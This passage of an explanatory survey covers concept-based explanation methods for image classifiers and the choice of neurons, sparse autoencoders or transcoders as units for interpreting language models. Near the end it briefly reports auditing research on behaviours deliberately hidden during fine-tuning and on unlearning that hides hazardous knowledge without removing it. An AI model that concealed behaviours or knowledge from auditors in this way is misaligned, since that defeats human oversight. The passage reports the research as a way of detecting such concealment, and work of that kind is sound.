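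To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images. The share of wrong captions differed between networks. Accuracy on images without captions showed how far each network relied on the picture, and TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy for cabs and cucumbers. Fifty people who looked at heat maps from two gradient methods correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The comparison favours TCAV somewhat, since the analysts had already chosen which two concepts to compare with it.

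### What else the examples have in common

If all the concept examples share a flaw, repeating the fit with new random images can't reveal it. Kim and colleagues found a harmless example when they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector fitted to photographs of chief executives. Pinstripes ranked first, presumably because the executives in the photographs wore suits.

Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*. They fitted vectors for more than 50 concepts in seven networks using Net2Vec, which outlines a concept by classifying each cell of the activation grid. They cut the objects out of test images, pasted them onto new backgrounds and measured how well the predicted outlines overlapped with the true ones.

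The overlap depended on the background. Compared with the average over all backgrounds, the outlines of trains were 32.5 per cent worse in engine rooms and 16.6 per cent better on open land. Potted plants were 16.5 per cent worse in gardens, perhaps because those scenes contain other plants. Schwalbe and colleagues are most concerned about animals on roads, because a safety check might not reveal that a driving system detects them poorly there. In their figures, however, the outlines of red foxes were only 0.9 per cent worse on roads and 3.5 per cent better in fields.

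Such a bias can come from the concept images or from the network. If a vector improves when the analyst fits it to examples with random backgrounds, the images caused at least part of the bias, and any bias that remains may come from the network. Random backgrounds improved performance on mixed test images, with little or no loss on the originals, and one new background per example was enough. The resulting vectors also pointed in clearly different directions from the old ones. The study did not test whether the biases it found cause the networks themselves to make errors. TCAV fits its vectors to whole images instead of single cells, so it is probably at least as prone to this problem.

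### Clustering segments

TCAV can test only the concepts someone thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) replaces TCAV's labelled examples with an automatic search called ACE. ACE takes 50 images of a class and uses SLIC to cut each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, runs the classifier on it and groups segments with similar activations. After removing outliers, it treats each group as a concept and calculates its TCAV score.

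The network's activations are used to judge which segments are alike, but the segments themselves come from an outside algorithm. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) note in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* that superpixels can split a basketball jersey in two, so the whole jersey never becomes a candidate. Enlarging the segments also changes their proportions and removes information about scale.

The groups nevertheless make sense to people. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out of six segments 99 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Removing the five most important concepts from each image made the classifier, Inception-V3, misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had previously got right. ACE also identified the players' jerseys, rather than the ball, as the most important concept for "basketball", a dependence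 few people would have tested for. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48.

### Factorising the activations

ACE discards segments that fit no group, and it doesn't measure what is lost. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Their method, ICE, doesn't cut up the image at all. It takes the activations at every position of the last convolutional layer, for many images of a class, and stacks them in a table V with one row per position and one column per channel. It then looks for two smaller tables, S and P, that approximately reproduce V:

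V = S·P + U

Each row of P is a concept vector, S records how strongly each concept is present at each position, and U is the remainder, which the method makes as small as possible. The method, called *non-negative matrix factorisation*, allows no negative numbers in S or P, so concepts can only add to each other. This tends to produce recognisable parts.

Suppose a layer has three channels, and ICE has found the concept vectors p1 = (2, 1, 0) and p2 = (0, 1, 2). A new image has four positions:

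| Position | Activations | Amount of p1 | Amount of p2 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Top right | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Bottom left | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Bottom right | (3, 0, 3) | 1 | 1 | (1, −2, 1) |
| Average | (2.25, 1.25, 1.75) | 1 | 0.75 | (0.25, −0.5, 0.25) |

Many classifiers average the last layer over all positions, then multiply each channel's average by a weight and add the results. If the weights for "dog" are (2, 1, −1), the score is 2 × 2.25 + 1.25 − 1.75 = 4. Applying the same weights to the concept vectors gives 5 for p1 and −1 for p2. The first concept contributes 1 × 5 = 5, the second contributes 0.75 × −1 = −0.75, and the remainder contributes −0.25, for a total of 4. This calculation uses no fitted surrogate or masked images. The amounts in each column form a map of where that concept appears.

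To measure the loss, Zhang and colleagues dropped the remainder and ran the rest of the network on S·P. With 30 or more concepts, this lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent. Principal component analysis, which has no non-negativity rule, lost slightly less accuracy and clustering lost the most, but people found the non-negative concepts easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a reply to Rudin's objection that a surrogate must sometimes be wrong. If exact explanations matter more than a few points of accuracy, developers can use the simplified network in place of the original.

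Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) combined the two approaches in *CRAFT*, which factorises the activations of square patches cut from the images. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), it adds a way to split a concept into sub-concepts using an earlier layer, a new estimate of importance, and a way to trace each concept back to pixels. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT traced this to two concepts, which Fel and colleagues call "dirt" and "ski pants". People clearing snow often wear ski pants, and the network apparently treated the astronaut's suit as ski pants. A heat map would have highlighted the legs without indicating why they contributed to the label "shovel".

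### Combining an outside segmenter with the network's activations

Concepts from factorisation follow the coarse grid of the last layer, so their outlines are blocky and often hard to identify. HU-MCD, which Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues presented in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), brings back an outside segmenter, SAM, but leaves the grouping and scoring to the classifier's activations:

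1. SAM outlines the objects and parts in 400 images of a class. The method ignores masks that cover less than 1 per cent of the image.
2. The classifier processes each segment along with its mask. From the second layer on, a masking scheme removes activations that come only from outside the segment, so the segment needs no enlarging and no grey surround.
3. A clustering algorithm groups segments whose activations lie in the same *subspace*, meaning that they are combinations of the same few directions. The number of groups equals the average number of segments per image.
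4. Principal component analysis picks the main directions in each group, and these define the concept.
5. The method splits the activations of a new image into one part per concept and a remainder, then multiplies each part by the class weights. As in ICE, the results add up to the class score.

HU-MCD takes its use of several directions per concept from MCD, an earlier method that has no segmenter. Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with MCD and ACE using a ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes. In the human study, 41 people saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts the region belonged to.

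| Method | Correct choices | Concepts rated recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% |

MCD's concepts were often recognisable individually but too similar to tell apart. The study shows that SAM's outlines make concepts easier for people to use, but not how much the classifier's activations contribute, since grouping SAM's segments using another network's activations might have worked just as well.

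Grobrügge and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests on 500 images, removing or adding concepts instead of regions. HU-MCD did best on both tests, although MCD came close on insertion, where ACE was hardly better than ordering the concepts at random. HU-MCD also extracted human hands as a concept for "tailed frog", because people often hold the frogs in the photographs.

Choi and Lim argue that HU-MCD has trouble with textures, colours and subtypes of objects. This is probably because it uses SAM, which outlines a zebra but is unlikely to outline its stripes separately. However, their evidence is a set of examples, such as types of aircraft, and the two methods explained different networks. Choi and Lim studied CLIP, which may distinguish aircraft more finely than a ResNet-50 does. They also object that HU-MCD can't formally relate a concept to a class. That seems too strong, since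 step 5 produces a score for each concept and class, but HU-MCD doesn't identify whether a concept is part of the object or a bias in the data.

### A branch that shares the classifier's activation maps

CE-FAM, Kuroki and Yamasaki's method, takes its image regions from the classifier and its concept vocabulary from outside it. It averages each activation map in every main layer of the classifier and passes the averages to a small added network, the branch. The branch learns to reproduce CLIP's numerical representation of the same image, without anyone having to label images. Since CLIP represents text in the same space, comparing the branch's output with CLIP's representation of "a photo of a blue feather" gives a score for that concept.

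CE-FAM finds the concept's region by applying Grad-CAM to the concept's score instead of the class's. It measures the concept's contribution by taking the 20 channels that matter most for the concept, replacing them one at a time with an average value, and recording how far the class probability falls. In one example, a ResNet-50 mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. "Yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and masking the yellow patches corrected the label.

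Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the regions with human-drawn outlines of objects, parts, colours and materials. Their accuracy measure is 0 for a random region and 1 for a perfect one, and a region above 0.5 counts as a hit. Using each method's first choice of region, CE-FAM scored hits on 14.9 per cent of concepts in a ResNet-50, compared with 10.5 and 4.8 per cent for two methods that assign each concept to a single neuron. The gap was much wider on a vision transformer, at 19.3 per cent against less than 2. CE-FAM did worse on colours, scoring hits on 11.4 per cent of them when each method was allowed four candidate regions, compared with 27.0 per cent for the better single-neuron method.

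Even at the best of these figures, most regions were wrong. Another, subtler problem is that the branch learns to recover CLIP's representation of the image from the classifier's activations, which can contain information that doesn't affect the label. The contribution step partly guards against this, but a channel may represent several concepts, and Kuroki and Yamasaki acknowledge that they have no correct contributions to check against.

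### Measuring the error of a set of concepts

Each of these papers tested its method in its own way. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) propose a common test in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. A reader who sees a list of concepts, how strongly each is present and how important each is will naturally combine them by multiplying and adding. The explanation therefore implies a surrogate for the network's last layer:

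implied score for a class = Σₖ (importance of concept k) × (amount of concept k)

In the ICE example, the implied score is 1 × 5 + 0.75 × (−1) = 4.25. The network's score is 4, so the error is 0.25. The measure, called SURF, averages this error over all classes and images. It also converts the scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of their absolute differences, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

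Earlier tests didn't evaluate what the reader sees. ICE's test rebuilds the activations and runs the real last layer on them, which no reader could do, and it never uses the importances. Kumar and Ahuja showed this with an explanation that is perfect by construction, because its directions and importances are the last layer's weights. When they replaced the importances with random numbers, ICE's test still showed perfect agreement. A test from another method, ConceptSHAP, trains a small network to rebuild the activations. In one version, the test matched the classifier's label for 9 per cent of images with the perfect explanation and 97.6 per cent with a completely random one. Kumar and Ahuja also reject tests that delete concepts, because it is unclear how to remove one concept without disturbing others or producing unrealistic activations.

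They then ranked seven methods on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class. CDISCO is based on singular value decomposition, another way of factorising a table. The last two rows are the artificial explanations.

| Explanation | Score error | Probability error | Same top label | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.37 |
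| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.15 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.15 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.09 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.07 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.01 |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Correct directions, random importances | 2.70 | 0.862 | 97.5% | 0.13 |
| Everything random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

Measured by probability error, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP are not meaningfully better than random importances, and CDISCO is worse. Earlier papers relied on agreement on the top label, which is a weak test because random importances reach 97.5 per cent.

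Whether this counts against the methods depends on what their explanations are meant to show. Kumar and Ahuja point out that most of the methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class. SURF then uses the "zebra" concepts to predict the zebra score of every image, including photographs of ships. Someone who only wants to know why a zebra photograph was labelled "zebra" may not need predictions for other images. The units also matter, because CRAFT's importances measure how much of the output's variation a concept accounts for, and Fel and colleagues did not design them as weights in a sum. But rank correlation, which ignores the overall scale, is also close to zero for CRAFT, so units can't be the whole explanation.

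The ranking changes with the task. MCD had a lower error than the sparse autoencoder on a network that predicted facial attributes. On a vision transformer that estimates ages, the autoencoder's implied ages were off by an average of 3.7 years and CDISCO's by 32.6. ICE and CRAFT could not be applied to it because transformers have negative activations.

As the number of concepts grew, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was more accurate than MCD only when both used few concepts, which qualifies the result of its deletion test. Both have an advantage in this comparison because each of their concepts contains several directions and so carries more information than a single vector.

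SURF applies only to the last layer, where the network really does multiply and add. It also compares outputs, so it measures fidelity, although Kumar and Ahuja call it faithfulness. A low error doesn't make an explanation useful. An explanation that uses each class's own weights as its one concept has no error at all, but the reader learns only that the network classified the image as a zebra because its activations pointed in the zebra direction.

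## Choosing internal units in a language model

Most concept methods for image classifiers read a single layer. A language model has dozens of layers, and explaining its output often requires following a computation through several of them. The analyst therefore needs units that are interpretable both in what activates them and in how they affect later layers. These units can be the model's own neurons or the features of a second network trained on the model's activations. From about 2023, most researchers chose the second network because single neurons seemed hard to interpret. Several studies in 2026 found neurons much easier to interpret than they had seemed.

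### What a neuron adds

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Every layer adds to this list. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately. The neurons are in the MLP. Each neuron i has an activation aᵢ and a fixed output vector wᵢ:

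stream after the MLP = stream before + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ

In most recent models the activation is a product of two numbers:

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ) × uᵢ

Here gᵢ, the *gate*, and uᵢ are different weighted sums of the residual stream, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so if gᵢ is 2 and uᵢ is 3, the neuron adds about 5.3 times its output vector to the stream. If uᵢ is −3 instead, it subtracts the same amount. Different inputs can make one neuron push the stream in opposite directions, so researchers often count its positive and negative sides, or *poles*, separately.

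### Superposition

One argument against using neurons as units is that a network may represent more independent concepts than it has neurons. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) explains that such a network can't give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others. The *superposition* hypothesis is that networks represent the extra concepts anyway, using directions that are only roughly at right angles. The concepts then interfere with each other, but this does little harm if few of them are present at once.

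Suppose two neurons have to represent five concepts, A to E. The concepts' directions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. A later layer reads a concept by measuring how far the activations point in its direction, subtracting 0.31 to remove interference from the neighbouring corners, and applying ReLU.

| Concepts present | Activations of the two neurons | Reading for A | B | C | D | E |
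|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0.31, 0.95) | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (1.31, 0.95) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and E | (0.62, 0) | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works for any single concept and for neighbours such as A and B. It fails for B and E, because their sum points towards A and the later layer responds as if A were present. The first neuron is also confusing on its own, because it is positive for A, B and E and negative for C and D. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a larger example, in which the AI company Anthropic trained a tiny model to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

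Early attempts to interpret real neurons seemed to confirm the hypothesis. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) recalls two results from 2023. In a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on Anthropic's rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

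### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does store many concepts in few neurons, a second network might unpack them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the usual formula for the feature activations f, and a decoder then rebuilds x from them:

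f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

In the original design, training minimises the error of this copy plus a penalty on the feature activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σₖ fₖ

Each column of W_dec has length 1 and is the direction of one feature. The penalty makes the autoencoder use few features at a time, and λ sets how much this sparsity counts relative to accurate reconstruction.

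Suppose an autoencoder has learned the five correct directions in the pentagon, and λ = 0.1. When only A is present, x is (1, 0) and the loss is lowest when feature A has an activation of 0.95, not 1, because the penalty slightly reduces every activation. When B and E are present, x is (0.62, 0). Rebuilding x from B and E takes an activation of 1 for each, with a penalty of 0.2, while rebuilding it from A alone takes an activation of 0.62, with a penalty of only 0.062. Training therefore favours A, even though A is absent. Such coincidences are rarer in a large model, which has thousands of directions, but the example shows that a perfect dictionary and a perfect copy don't guarantee a correct list of concepts.

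Real copies are also far from perfect. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing a language model's residual stream at one layer with the copy from one of the best autoencoders of the time. Performance usually fell to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers had reported the rise in *loss*, the model's prediction error, on a linear scale, which made the damage look small. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes much more compute when it is already low. Autoencoders have improved since 2024, but a linear scale is still misleading.

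The features can also divide concepts in unexpected ways. In *splitting*, a larger dictionary breaks one concept into several narrower ones. In *absorption*, a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general feature should cover, and the general one no longer activates on them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the example of a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. Autoencoders have also done poorly at *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a unit. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found that even simple baselines outperformed them. Readable features are also weak evidence of what a network has learned, since dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can produce them too.

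### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point but not how the model got there. A *transcoder* receives the input of an MLP and learns to reproduce its output through a few active features, so it imitates a step of the computation. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, use this form:

f(x) = W₂·TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip·x + b₂

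TopK keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, so training needs no sparsity penalty and the only loss is the squared error between f(x) and the MLP's actual output. The term W_skip·x, which makes this a *skip transcoder*, captures the part of the MLP's behaviour that a linear map can approximate.

Paulo and colleagues compared skip transcoders with autoencoders trained on the output of the same MLPs. Each transcoder and autoencoder had 32 active features. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the feature was active in a set of texts. The table shows how often those judgements were right, and how much the target model's loss rose when the researchers replaced the MLP outputs with the copies produced by the transcoders or autoencoders.

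| Target model | Correct judgements, SAE | Correct judgements, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders did better on both measures in every model. But a transcoder without the skip term raised the loss of Pythia 160M by 1.23 per cent, more than the autoencoder did. The closer match therefore depends on the skip term, which has no features to read. Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting it to future work.

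A transcoder is a surrogate, and it can reproduce a network's outputs while computing them differently. Suppose someone trains a transcoder on the toy network using only images in which x1 and x2 appear together or not at all. The feature ReLU(x1), with an output weight of 4, would then imitate h1 without error. On an image with x1 but not x2, the real h1 is 0, but the transcoder's feature still adds 4.

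### Replacement models

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, used transcoders to trace whole computations. Their *cross-layer transcoder* has a set of features at each layer, and each feature can contribute to the MLP output at its own layer and every later one:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ·xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ (over layers m ≤ l) W_decᵐ→ˡ·aᵐ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, and ŷˡ is the copy of that layer's MLP output yˡ. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

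loss = Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ·Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c·‖W_dec,ᵢˡ‖·aᵢˡ)

The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty barely increases when a strongly active feature grows stronger. The penalty therefore depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate, which should reduce the shrinkage seen in the pentagon example.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7 per cent.

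The researchers then built two versions of the model to study. In the *replacement model*, the transcoder replaces every MLP, and attention runs as usual. The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers used only those that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Small errors that accumulated across layers also reduced agreement.

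The *local replacement model* applies to one prompt. It adds back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer as a fixed number, and keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run, so its output matches the original exactly. The researchers then draw a graph in which each connection shows how much one active feature contributed to another. The missing parts appear as *error nodes*, which have an effect but are not explained. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

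Adding the errors back guarantees the exact match, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. LIME's surrogate also fits one input, but it has to match only the network's outputs. A replacement model also has to match the activations at every layer, which rules out many wrong mechanisms but not all. To test for the remaining ones, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the local replacement model and made the corresponding changes in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. Over a longer range, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the original model.

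A cross-layer transcoder can also oversimplify. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, transcoders fitted to single layers showed a path of seven successive Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder merged these into features at the first layer. The resulting graph was easier to read, but it no longer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, which may be what the original model does.

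The method fails on some prompts. When a text repeats "Aunt Sally", the graph attributes the second "Sally" to the first but doesn't show why the model attended to it, because the method freezes the attention patterns. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where Haiku's refusal came from. Graphs also leave out inactive features, so they can miss cases where a model answers a question because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

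Replacing attention too would fill one of these gaps. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) attempts this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using separate transcoders to imitate which positions each attention head attends to, what it copies and what the MLPs compute. This leaves fewer parts frozen but puts more of the explanation inside trained copies.

### Decomposing the weights

A third approach splits up the weights instead of the activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, trained so that, on any one input, most of them can be removed without changing the output. The toy network's first-layer weight matrix has rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). One part could contain the weights from x1 and x2 to h1, and the other the weight from x3 to h2. On an image that shows only x3, removing the first part doesn't change the output.

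In this example the parts match the neurons, but a part can also include weights from many neurons that work together, and a neuron that serves two functions can belong to two parts. When the parts add up to the original weights, the decomposition avoids the copying error that a dictionary introduces. But many splits have the same sum, so the result depends on what the training procedure rewards. Ameisen and colleagues noted in 2025 that such methods had succeeded only in small-scale settings.

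A simpler variant splits one neuron's weight vector at a time without running the model. It compares the vector with the model's vocabulary and rotates it until it finds components that strongly favour a few related words.

Any attempt to infer a model's program from its weights faces another problem. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that all features pass information through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. Two features can therefore have a large weight between them by accident, even if they are never active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the weights between transcoder features went unused across millions of tokens. An analyst who looked only at the weights might mistake these *interference weights* for part of the mechanism.

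Weight decomposition also gives an argument for using neurons as units. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, cites a decomposition by the interpretability company Goodfire that found fewer live parts in the MLPs than neurons. If the neurons were in superposition, we would expect more parts than neurons. Linsefors argues that models compress concepts in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but that doing so in the neurons would create too much interference. The argument is only suggestive, because the decomposition could have missed some parts.

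### Neuron circuits as small as dictionary circuits

A *circuit* is a subset of units responsible for some behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested whether circuits made of neurons need to be larger than circuits made of dictionary features. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does" rather than "do". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

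The test replaces the activation of every unit outside the circuit C with its average over the dataset, then measures m, the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one:

faithfulness = (m with only C intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

*Completeness* uses the same formula but averages out the circuit and leaves everything else intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the toy network, the average activations over the sixteen images are 0.25 for h1 and 0.5 for h2. For the full image, the output is 5 with both units intact, 4.5 with only h1 intact, and 1.5 with neither intact, so the circuit {h1} has a faithfulness of 3/3.5, or 0.86. Averaging out only h1 gives an output of 2, and so a completeness of 0.14. This kind of faithfulness shows that a circuit is enough to preserve a behaviour, but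 not that anyone understands how it works.

Two changes made neurons competitive with autoencoder features. The first was to build circuits from the neurons' own activations. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons, and switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was to rank the units with RelP, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, instead of integrated gradients. RelP treats each non-linear step as linear for the given input and needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten. With both changes, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. This matched the circuits built from autoencoder features, even though the researchers had let those circuits include the autoencoder's error as a unit.

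This result conflicts with the finding by Ameisen and colleagues that transcoders substantially outperformed neurons on all their measures. Ameisen and colleagues kept the most active neurons, which Arora and colleagues consider an unfair test because a very active neuron may have little effect on the output in question. Arora and colleagues instead selected neurons by their estimated effect. But verb agreement is a simple behaviour with an obvious right answer, and a method that works on it may not work on much else.

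Arora and colleagues therefore also tried a question with a hidden step, asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, their method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Transcoders had revealed similar groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Strengthening or weakening each group changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing "Texas", for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. The test confirms the role of the selected neurons but leaves out most of the 257.

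### How many jobs a neuron has

Small circuits are more useful if each neuron in them has a single role. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that most do, estimating from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main role, about 7 per cent have two related roles, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

On this account, neurons look polysemantic because they develop additional functions from their main one during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The three look unrelated to someone who sees only the finished neuron. Cammarata also returned to InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied the best-known evidence for superposition, including a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to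 interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Smaller versions of the network had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds, rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on how one defines "one thing" and how many weak activations one counts. The strongest activations of a "Titanic" neuron are about the ship, while weaker ones include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Whether these count as one thing or three is partly a matter of judgement. The image results are more convincing about causation because they come from changing the network and observing the effect, but they concern a different kind of network.

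In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, relied less on judging which texts belong together. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Neurons had most of their effect through the highest 3 per cent and the lowest 3 per cent of their activations.

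They then sorted each neuron's activations into *modes*, according to which earlier components caused them and which later ones used them. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Some were polysemantic, but had few enough modes to list. Language-model agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons, which let a judge tell texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95 per cent accuracy. Setting weak activations to zero is a better test than reading examples, because it shows directly that the model can do without them. But the 2.9 per cent rise is measured on the linear scale that Bushnaq warned about, so the loss of ability may be larger than it sounds.

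### Three objections to neurons

Anthropic's Fellows Program published two studies of neurons in November 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines three reasons for not using neurons as units of analysis: individual neurons fire on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept can change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. It considers both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

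One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, so it has a single function, although it is polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automatic description based on the texts that activated it didn't mention "John". In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

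Researchers tested the objection about layers by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The objection about facts was partly right. It usually takes changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so it would be hard to remove a fact by editing one neuron. However, those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so an analyst can still read how the model recalls it.

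These results rely on the *J-lens*, a tool that translates a direction inside the model into the words it promotes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the J-lens averages over many positions in text, some of which add a lot of noise, and describe an improved version. Noise could make a neuron look less coherent than it is. But because the J-lens expresses everything in words, it could also miss a second function that has no word, such as tracking position in a list.

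### Neurons compared with trained tools

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open models, using the texts that activated them, their descriptions and the words they promoted. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering.

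We would expect this if neurons carry real but incomplete information. A trained classifier is the better choice for someone with a thousand labelled examples of harmful text. Neurons are more useful when there are no examples because nobody yet knows what to look for. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find behaviours that had been deliberately hidden during fine-tuning. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Comparing versions is simple because fine-tuning leaves each neuron in place, whereas a dictionary fitted to one version may not fit the other.

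The neurons needed no training, but selecting them still depended on outside models, because a language model wrote their descriptions and Claude often chose the neurons.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

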